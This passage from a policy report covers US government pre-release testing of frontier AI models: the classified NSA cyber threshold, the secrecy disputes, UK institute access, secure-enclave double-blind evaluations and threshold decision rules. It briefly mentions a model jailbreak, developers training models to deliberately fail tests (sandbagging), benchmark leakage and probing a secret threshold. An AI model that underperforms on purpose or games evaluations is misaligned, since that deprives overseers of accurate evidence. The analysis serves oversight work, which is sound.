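Google's case caused less trouble. The company said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

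### The framework that nobody published

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official saying so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The tests and the threshold are classified. The order does not classify the framework itself, but the official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone.

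Staff met companies the next day. Three unnamed sources said the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. She called the document a draft and wrote that it was unclear whether it was final, although the White House had said it was complete a day earlier.

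The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, it explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. This fits the administration's wish to see American open models used worldwide, which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described at an August conference (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)).

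This is a strange boundary for verification, because a company can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards, as Anthropic did, but it cannot recall published weights. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist on AI policy, replied that voluntary testing "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He is probably right about Chinese models, but an American developer of open models could have taken part before release.

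Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and that many conversations with frontier companies were under way. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that he named no companies and did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model. His remarks don't establish that the programme was running.

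### From September to December

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covers. He also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Meanwhile, the White House started a separate scheme. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the Accord, which the President described as "self-policing", with the June order, under which the government would examine models.

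On 3 December, officials met the signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may learn a lot about safety controls, but the Accord gives them no role in deciding whether a model meets the NSA's threshold.

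The NSA does publish some of its work on AI, including ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, which it issued with CISA and NIST on 16 October (National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026)). Developers can use them to contain a misbehaving agent, but not to work out whether a model is covered.

CAISI has become a less useful source for outsiders. In June, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) addresses both the reported pause and the classified benchmark.

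By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026)). Critics fear this could politicise its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

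As far as is publicly known, the government had not named any covered models by early December. Its actions in June and July, before the framework existed, are therefore the main evidence of how it treats powerful models.

| Event | What the government stated | What unnamed sources reported | Public evidence of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | That it had restricted foreign nationals' access, and later that it had lifted the controls | That another company had apparently raised the alarm | Anthropic's description of a possible jailbreak |
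| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Little in public; OpenAI disclosed the request | That the administration had approved the broad launch | No government test results |
| Voluntary framework | That it was complete and that the threshold is classified | That the White House would not publish it, and who attended the meeting | None |
| NSA access to models | That the NSA wanted access to all of them | That the NSA was already using a version of Mythos | None from the classified benchmark |

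The evidence for the entries in the third column varies in strength. Axios had three sources for the plan to keep the framework private, and the framework was still unpublished two months later, which supports their account. The tip-off is harder to check, because the Brennan Center says only that it apparently happened.

### The NSA as evaluator and user

The NSA tests models for their hacking ability, and it also wants to use that ability. Defense One cites a New York Times report, based on current and former officials, that the agency was experimenting with versions of Mythos. It was reportedly testing the defences of US military networks and finding out how well the model could spot weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

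A good argument for this combination is that people who break into networks for a living can recognise when a model has found a serious new method of attack. They also know which weaknesses foreign intelligence services already exploit.

The drawback is that the NSA may benefit from where it sets the threshold. A lower threshold would cover more models, which its staff could then see early. If a model found a valuable flaw in widely used software during a test, officials might disagree over whether to exploit it or have it repaired. The order provides for rules on confidentiality and on how the government may use a model, which could prevent this, but outsiders can't read those rules. No public evidence shows that the NSA has set the threshold to suit itself.

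The NSA also depends on the companies whose models it assesses. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the export control dispute because of another department's restriction.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The order concentrates authority slightly less than this suggests, because the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark and the threshold. But the Director makes the final determination, and the other officials can only advise.

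Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which work mainly for the government. They have secure facilities and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.

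This would give the NSA a second technical opinion without making the tests public. However, the centres Liu names already work with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less clearly independent of the NSA than of Anthropic or OpenAI. The Defense Department could reduce this problem by guaranteeing their funding for several years and letting them report any disagreement to a congressional committee. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, and time is short if testing has to fit into 30 days.

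### The arguments about secrecy

Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Hickok (2026) opposes the system in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but explains that adversaries could study a public benchmark to work out which attacks the US government can and cannot detect. If the test included unpatched software flaws, publishing it would also help criminals find them.

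Developers could also train a model on a public benchmark, either to fail it and avoid the label or to do well and impress customers. These dangers justify hiding the questions, but preventing developers from training on them doesn't require classification. CAISI has used unclassified benchmarks with private questions, and the UK AISI describes its ranges publicly without revealing the solutions. Classification is more clearly necessary when a task draws on intelligence about foreign hackers or on the NSA's own methods.

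The reasons for secrecy are weaker still for the rest of the process, because an adversary would learn little about American cyber defences from a deadline, an appeal procedure or the qualifications for trusted partners. The White House has not explained why it is withholding these details, and Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside criticism.

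De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to an older compromise in US export controls. For decades, the rules have included public technical limits for sensitive products, such as the length of encryption keys. Companies could check whether the rules applied to them, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

Because the threshold is classified, a developer can't predict whether its next model will be covered. It can ask, but asking is easier for a company with regular contacts in Washington than for a small one that was not invited to the August meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' concern that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

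Customers have to plan for sudden interruptions. When Anthropic turned off its models in June, businesses that relied on them got no warning, and no conditions for restoring access had been published. Customers still can't look up which models face the same risk.

Members of Congress can't readily tell whether the NSA applies the threshold evenly. According to Hickok, the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says outsiders will not learn what the criteria are, who the trusted partners are or even which companies the government invited.

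Even treatment is an especially sensitive issue for Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after it refused to drop limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge called the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the June restrictions, and no public evidence shows that it did. But nobody outside the government can compare the jailbreak in Fable 5 with weaknesses in rival models that stayed on sale.

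Publishing only which models are covered would help, but it would partly reveal the threshold. Suppose five models scored 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 per cent on a public hacking test and the NSA announced that the top two were covered. Anyone could infer that the threshold lay roughly between 50 and 65 per cent on that test. Honest developers could use this to plan ahead, but a dishonest one could aim to score just below the threshold.

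A cleared inspector general could avoid this drawback by comparing the classified scores with the Director's decisions to check for even treatment. The public would have to trust the inspector, but at least someone outside the programme would have checked.

### Licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, argues that the system is voluntary "in name only". In his view, the restrictions on Anthropic threatened every other developer. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted the request to limit GPT-5.6 and then waited for the administration's approval. Conner warns that a president could use this power to favour political allies or companies he has invested in.

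Criticism also came from outside Conner's left-leaning think tank. A post from the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours faster technological progress, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing" system. *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements.

Part of this argument is inference. OpenAI did not say it agreed out of fear, and Google released its cyber model without any reported delay. The executive order also lets a company proceed if the government says nothing, whereas a true licensing system would bar it from selling its product until the government approved it.

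This legal difference may not reassure a company that saw Anthropic lose its main products for 19 days. The Brennan Center expects developers to fear legal and financial consequences if they release a model over the government's objections. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Conner's, which is that the government has shown it can stop or delay a release and developers have reason to seek its approval. Two cases from one summer don't show that it will approve every major model from now on.

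Conner accepts that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, courts could review that use, and Congress might be able to override it. Anthropic has called for a similar statutory process.

Public support for the order is harder to find than criticism. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to delay it in May. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, and Trump worried that it would hold back innovation. According to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. That suggests he would accept a short review, but it isn't evidence that he supports a secret threshold.

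OpenAI's position is similar. It commented on the draft framework, complied with the request about GPT-5.6 and, according to the Associated Press, urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company evidently favours some kind of government testing, but these actions are not an endorsement of keeping the rules private. Altman's "bad news" suggests he would have preferred an open launch.

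### A public screen with a secret test behind it

De Mooy proposes that the government keep the detailed tests classified but publish a screen based on training compute or general capabilities, so that developers can tell in advance whether officials will review a model.

If the compute screen were 10^26 FLOP, for example, the government would review every model above that amount, and the NSA would use its secret test to decide which were dangerous. Congress could compare the number of models above the screen with the number reviewed and ask about any missing models.

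A compute screen would again raise the problems of relying on declared figures and missing capable models below the threshold. De Mooy accepts that compute does not define risk, and would add capability tests, checks for important changes after training and a power to update the criteria. The government would also need the power to review a model below the threshold if it had a specific reason for concern.

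She would also change the later stages. Each review would have a fixed time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a named legal power. The developer would get written reasons, with secret details removed, and could appeal to another authority. Each year, the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

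Automatic release at the deadline would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely. It would also allow the release of a dangerous model if the tests were unfinished and nobody could yet justify a restriction. A short extension with written reasons might be safer, as long as the government could use it only once.

De Mooy and Liu both want published criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy wrote in August that about 100 organisations had early access but nobody had published the rules for choosing them. Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then write criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital group or water company could then see why it had been refused. The secrecy may be depriving smaller operators of tools they need to repair their systems, although the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users.

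### What Congress could change

Making the order's testing compulsory would require a new act of Congress or authority under an existing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, under the voluntary approach, major developers might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for hackers.

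Several proposals would address parts of this:

- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, would introduce transparency duties, independent audits and security testing for frontier models. De Mooy gives its compute threshold as 10^26 FLOP, which developers could check for themselves.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would make evaluation before deployment mandatory for certain models.
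- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident.

Conner also mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address processes for frontier models and limits on the power to restrict them.

The discussion draft would do the most to make coverage predictable, because its compute threshold is public. But that threshold alone would not replace the NSA's cyber test, and an audit would not necessarily show whether the NSA had treated two similar models alike. A law could require the agency to give its scores and reasons to the congressional intelligence committees, which already handle classified material. Some elected representatives could then check the decisions, but customers and smaller developers would still depend on what the law required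 the government to publish.

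## What evaluators may share with developers, other governments and the public

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased American model and finds that it can break into a water company's control software. The evaluators then have a score, a transcript of the attack, the test and the software flaw the model exploited. If the NSA took part, there may also be a classified threshold to compare the score with. Different rules protect each of these, so the evaluators can share more with some people than with others.

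| Recipient | What can usually pass | What holds back the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Scores, general findings and transcripts of unclassified tests | Classification, staff without clearance, the need to reuse the test |
| Other agencies in the same country | Most results, if the agency needs them for its work | Limits set by the agency that supplied the information, terms agreed with the developer |
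| Allied governments | Whatever the home government and the developer both agree to share | Bans on foreign release, export controls, political decisions |
| Private evaluators | Unclassified methods and results | Lack of clearance, non-disclosure agreements |
| The public | Summaries and selected scores | All of the above, plus exemptions from freedom-of-information law |

### Telling the developer

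The developer needs the result most urgently because it can repair the model or delay its release. If the test was unclassified, CAISI can send the score and the transcript. If it was classified, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 requires a person to have a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know" before seeing the classified information. Many AI researchers have no clearance, and foreign nationals generally cannot get one. A company's cleared security officer might therefore know why a model worried the government but be unable to tell the engineers who could fix it.

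An agency can get around this by writing a less sensitive version, as the NNSA did with its list of warning signs for nuclear conversations. In the water company example, this version might describe the type of attack but leave out the flaw. The engineers could then train the model to refuse such requests, but only the evaluators could check whether it now refused the request that had worked.

Even unclassified feedback can spoil a test, because a developer that sees the questions may train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. An evaluator can protect the test by sending only the scores and a few examples. But the developer then has less information and cannot tell whether the model failed a question because the question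 was faulty.

The European Commission has less freedom to withhold evidence from a developer it wants to fine, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives a company access to its own file, except for other people's confidential information and business secrets.

### Passing results between public bodies

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. The article protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and classified information, among other things. The duty also covers outside experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model.

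The Commission and national authorities can exchange confidential information with each other. They may also share it with regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The AI Office could not send a developer's training logs to a foreign institute checking the same model without such an arrangement.

Under the same article, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. This limits the damage from a leak but makes it harder to check a finding later. If the AI Office recalculated a compute figure from a developer's logs and then deleted the logs, a second inspector would have to ask the developer for them again. The Office could keep a hash of the original files so that the inspector could check whether the new copies match.

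In the United States, the TRAINS Taskforce gives CAISI a regular way to work with agencies that hold secrets. An agency can mark a classified document so that others need its permission to share it. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. CAISI could therefore give a developer's data to Department of Energy scientists for a test, but the scientists could not use it freely in later work.

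### Private evaluators and their contracts

A private evaluator usually has to accept the developer's terms before it sees anything confidential. METR's agreement on GPT-5.6 Sol let OpenAI block conclusions that relied on non-public information. A contract like this can also prevent the evaluator from warning a government, unless the contract makes an exception or the law overrides it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes similar practical burdens: lengthy legal agreements, visits to secure sites and significant limits on the questions researchers may ask.

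Governments sign such agreements too. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with confidential data, is a cooperative research and development agreement. Under the federal law on these agreements, an agency must protect trade secrets that its partner supplies. It may also withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint research for up to five years, by which time an AI result would be largely outdated.

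### What the public can request

Anyone can request US federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but several of its nine exemptions could cover a model evaluation. An agency can withhold:

- properly classified information;
- information that another statute protects, such as a 1959 law covering the NSA's activities;
- trade secrets and confidential commercial information;
- internal advice given before a decision.

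The commercial exemption is broad. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the requirement to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Information now qualifies if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, and most of what a developer gives an evaluator meets both conditions.

An agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. This could allow the release of the deadlines and appeal procedures in the White House's testing framework without exposing the classified benchmark. Requesters have had to go to court, however. In September, a nonprofit watchdog sued for records on what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier AI (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). That month, the Protect Democracy Project reached an agreement with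 the administration after a lawsuit under the act, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A European customer can therefore learn that a model is on the list, but may not be able to see the evidence for listing it.

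### The restrictions on CAISI's reports

CAISI used to be the main source of public test results from the US government. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, said that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had paused CAISI's public assessments. The Journal's unnamed sources said CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies. They also said the White House had told it to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

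In reply to the newspaper, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She said only that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. But later events support the newspaper's account. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had started asking why.

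The pause does not seem to have covered everything, since CAISI and the UK AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July and their findings became public. Unflattering results about a foreign competitor may be easier to publish than results about an American model that the government is still reviewing.

Withholding evaluation details affects other evaluators as well as the public. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek described the benchmarks, settings and scoring CAISI used, so that others could spot errors or try to reproduce the results. A classified report can be just as accurate, but far fewer people can check it for mistakes.

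### What the UK AISI publishes

The UK AISI decides case by case what to publish. In February 2024, it said it would publish some results but withhold proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. It would also keep details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests. Its first results, in May 2024, covered five leading models but identified them only by colours such as Red and Purple, so readers could not tell which developer should act on the findings.

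The institute has since become more open, and its 2026 reports on cyber ranges name the models and give the number of attempts and known mistakes in the set-up. But no law requires it to publish any particular result. Like American agencies, it can refuse a freedom-of-information request to protect national security, commercial interests or information that a company gave in confidence.

### The dispute over the UK's access

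The UK AISI can only publish results for models it has tested, and in September it lost access to an important one. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving the institute access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The Financial Times reported that British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

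Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) had requested a meeting with the institute in July, and on 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to ask the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to arrange it urgently. In a letter to Byrne that month, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute was in daily contact with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

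Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK AISI until the US government had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the request to the models the companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, and that this was its policy for "every new frontier model".

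This policy may also explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. OpenAI shared GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so either the policy did not yet apply to everyone or American officials had already finished with that model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited weeks of talks with the US government and developers, including at a meeting the King hosted in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

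Narayan did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. But the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it was again getting at least some American models early.

### What had changed since 2024

The American and British governments had once tested models together. In April 2024, they signed an agreement to develop tests jointly. The American institute then signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it planned to give the companies feedback in collaboration with the British institute. Both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports on them in November and December.

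Each institute ran its own tests on the same model, so a mistake by one was more likely to be noticed. The developers also heard from two governments at once. By September 2026, the White House wanted the American tests to come first, and the British institute had to wait for permission it could not demand.

There is a reasonable case for that order. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, giving more organisations access increases the risk that the model or its findings will leak. An American official would also want time to repair American systems first. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and a delay leaves them exposed for longer if criminals find the flaws some other way.

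The United States may also lose useful results by making the UK wait. The Associated Press reports that CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AISI's. The UK AISI might find a problem that the smaller American team missed, but the wait would delay that discovery.

The main lesson for the UK is that a good testing team does not guarantee access. The institute has no statutory power over developers, and the most advanced developers are American. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country using other people's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any agreement is, but that he was confident the institute would be able to test the latest models (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

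The UK could rely on American results instead, but it would have to trust tests it might not be allowed to see. British intelligence agencies have long shared secrets with the NSA and may learn more about them than the public does. That would help ministers decide how to protect government networks, but it would not help the UK AISI check whether the Americans had used a weak scaffold or too few attempts.

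Other countries have even less influence over the companies. A law like the AI Act helps when a developer sells a model in Europe, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission had little basis for demanding it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK AISI coordinates, includes the US, the EU and Singapore among its ten members (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Its members have compared methods for automated testing, as NIST described in February. Agreed methods would help members interpret each other's results, but membership does not entitle them to access to a model.

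### Confirming a result without seeing everything

Evaluators have to keep some information secret, but they can still let others check part of their work. The simplest way is to publish the method and withhold the questions. Outsiders can then judge the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring rule. A trusted inspector could also read a random sample of the withheld questions. If 5 per cent of a large set were faulty, a sample of 59 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty question.

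The evaluator can publish a hash of the file containing the complete test before testing starts. The hash reveals nothing useful about the questions if the file includes a long random number. An inspector who later sees the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody changed the test after seeing the results.

The evaluator reports the result in a signed attestation, a short statement that gives the hash of the model, the version of the test, the date and the finding, with a digital signature. Anyone can confirm who signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. An allied government could accept a finding of "above the threshold" without receiving the score. The signature does not show that the test was sound, so the recipient still has to trust the evaluator's competence.

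Even a brief answer like this can leak information if a developer can ask repeatedly. Suppose a secret threshold is a whole number from 1 to 100, and a developer knows its models' scores and can produce a model with any score it likes. Each answer would halve the remaining possibilities, so seven answers would find the threshold, since 2^7 is 128. Real developers cannot control scores that precisely, but they have many checkpoints to ask about. An authority could limit the number of enquiries about each model.

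A second team with the right clearances can also repeat the test, which would catch errors in running or scoring it. But if the second team copies the first team's scaffold and token limit, it will also copy any weakness in them. It would be better for the second team to receive the model and a description of the capability, build its own set-up and compare results only at the end. The joint tests of 2024 came close to this. A British team could do the same for a classified American test if the United States agreed to release the material to it.

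### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

All these methods require the evaluator or the developer to disclose confidential material. An evaluator that tests a closed model through an API reveals its questions to the developer, and a developer that sends out its weights risks losing its most valuable asset. Google DeepMind, OpenMined and several evaluators have tried a design that avoids both disclosures.

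The test runs in a secure enclave, another name for the trusted execution environment found in chips such as the H100. It encrypts everything in its memory with a key that exists only inside the chip, so even the cloud company that owns the machine should be unable to read the data. Trask and colleagues describe seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
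2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special control.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and compares it with the expected value.
4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that will work with the other's.
5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection. It may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
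6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both sides then approve the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

The UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined tried an early version in 2024. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the secret material. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, or about 4 per cent of the time. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

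The 2026 pilots used model weights and test prompts that were actually confidential. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused prompts from a benchmark called AILuminate, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in the local context. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves, so evaluators using this design do not have to accept an automatic score.

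In March, CAISI announced its own project with OpenMined to study evaluations where the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national-security reasons (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026)). The announcement includes no results, so the Google pilots are better evidence of what the technique can do.

### What the design assumes

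An enclave reduces the number of parties an evaluator has to trust, but the evaluator still relies on the chip maker to keep its signing keys safe and not to work with the cloud company to break the protection. The software inside the enclave must also have no flaw that leaks data. Anyone can normally rebuild that software from its public source code and check that the hash matches, except for the lowest layers, whose source code the chip maker keeps closed.

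The Google pilot fell short of this standard in several ways, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or rely on the list of approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running. Google therefore owned the model, rented out the machine and confirmed what software was running on it. A regulator that suspected a developer of cheating would want someone else to at least provide the machine and confirm the software.

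The technique also has to work on a larger scale. The pilot used a single H100 chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed from the enclave at less than 5 per cent, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published before the Google pilots, called for significant efficiency improvements before anyone could use the approach on frontier systems. The 2024 pilot team also warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model's design.

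A cyber range would be harder to protect than a list of prompts. The enclave would have to contain the simulated network and the agent's tools, or connect to them safely, and run for many hours. The evaluators would also need full transcripts to check for cheating, which might reveal more about the model than its developer wants to share.

An enclave also does not prove that the developer uploaded the model it sells. Comparing hashes of the weights would settle this only if someone could inspect the developer's servers.

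A government could use enclaves to let an ally test a model without sending the weights abroad, which might ease American worries about theft. Enclaves alone would not have settled the September dispute, because the White House also wanted time to test the models and secure American systems before anyone in London could find out what the models could do.

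## Deciding on incomplete or disputed evidence

At some point an authority has to stop collecting evidence and decide whether a model is above the threshold. It may have only a declared compute figure with a wide margin of error, a cloud provider's records for part of a training run, or results from ten attempts at a cyber range, which are too few to estimate the model's success rate precisely.

The decision is easy if all the plausible figures fall on the same side of the threshold. If they don't, the authority has to judge which side is more likely or find better evidence.

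### The two errors

When an authority misses a model that is above the threshold, the public bears most of the risk, because a potentially dangerous model is not subjected to the evaluations and security measures that the law requires. Honest competitors are also put at a disadvantage, since they pay for safeguards that the other developer avoids.

The authority can also wrongly classify a model as above the threshold. The developer then pays for evaluations and reports it did not have to provide, and its customers may wait longer for the model. The authority wastes staff time too, which matters for an office as small as the EU's.

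The right balance depends on how much worse one error is than the other. To keep the expected cost down, the authority should classify a model when:

probability that it is above > cost of wrong classification ÷ (cost of wrong classification + cost of a miss)

If missing a model that crosses the threshold does ten times as much harm as wrongly classifying one that doesn't, the authority should act once the probability that a model has crossed it exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should act only above 50 per cent. Nobody has reliable figures for these harms. A 9 per cent probability would be a poor reason to fine anyone, but it could justify asking for more records, which is a small burden on the developer.

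### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, developers declare 4,000 models below a threshold, but 400 of them (10 per cent) are above it. The authority compares each declaration with cloud billing records. This check catches 60 per cent of the 400 models above the threshold and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 3,600.

It flags 240 models correctly and 180 wrongly, so a flagged model has a 57 per cent chance of being above the threshold (240 out of 420). Of the 3,580 models it clears, 160 (about 4.5 per cent) are above the threshold.

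A flagged model is therefore only slightly more likely than not to be above the threshold, because models below it are nine times as common, even though the check rarely flags them. If only 1 per cent of declarations were false, a flagged model would have an 11 per cent chance of being above the threshold. Authorities do not know the true share of false declarations, so they should test their conclusions against several plausible values.

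Suppose the authority also checks every model with power meters that it controls. This check has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of those in the billing records.

| Result of the two checks | Models really above | Models really below | Chance of being above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the model | 144 | 9 | 94 per cent |
| Only one flags it | 192 | 342 | 36 per cent |
| Both clear it | 64 | 3,249 | 1.9 per cent |

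If both checks flag a model, the case for classifying it is strong, and if both clear it, the remaining doubt falls by more than half. When the checks disagree, the authority's decision depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. If the probability that the model meets the threshold is 36 per cent, the authority should classify it if missing a qualifying model is ten times as harmful as wrongly classifying one, but not if the two errors are equally harmful.

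This improvement disappears if both checks use the developer's own data. Suppose a developer deletes part of its scheduler logs, then calculates both its chip-hours and its electricity use from what remains. The two figures will agree even though both are wrong. In the extreme case, the second check always repeats the result of the first, so a model with two flags still has only a 57 per cent chance of being above the threshold. An authority that treated the checks as independent would put that chance at 94 per cent. It would also put the chance for a model with two clearances at 1.9 per cent, when it was 4.5 per cent.

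According to Erben and colleagues, estimates from the two standard methods can differ by up to a factor of two, which makes it harder to blame a mismatch on dishonesty.

### When honesty pays

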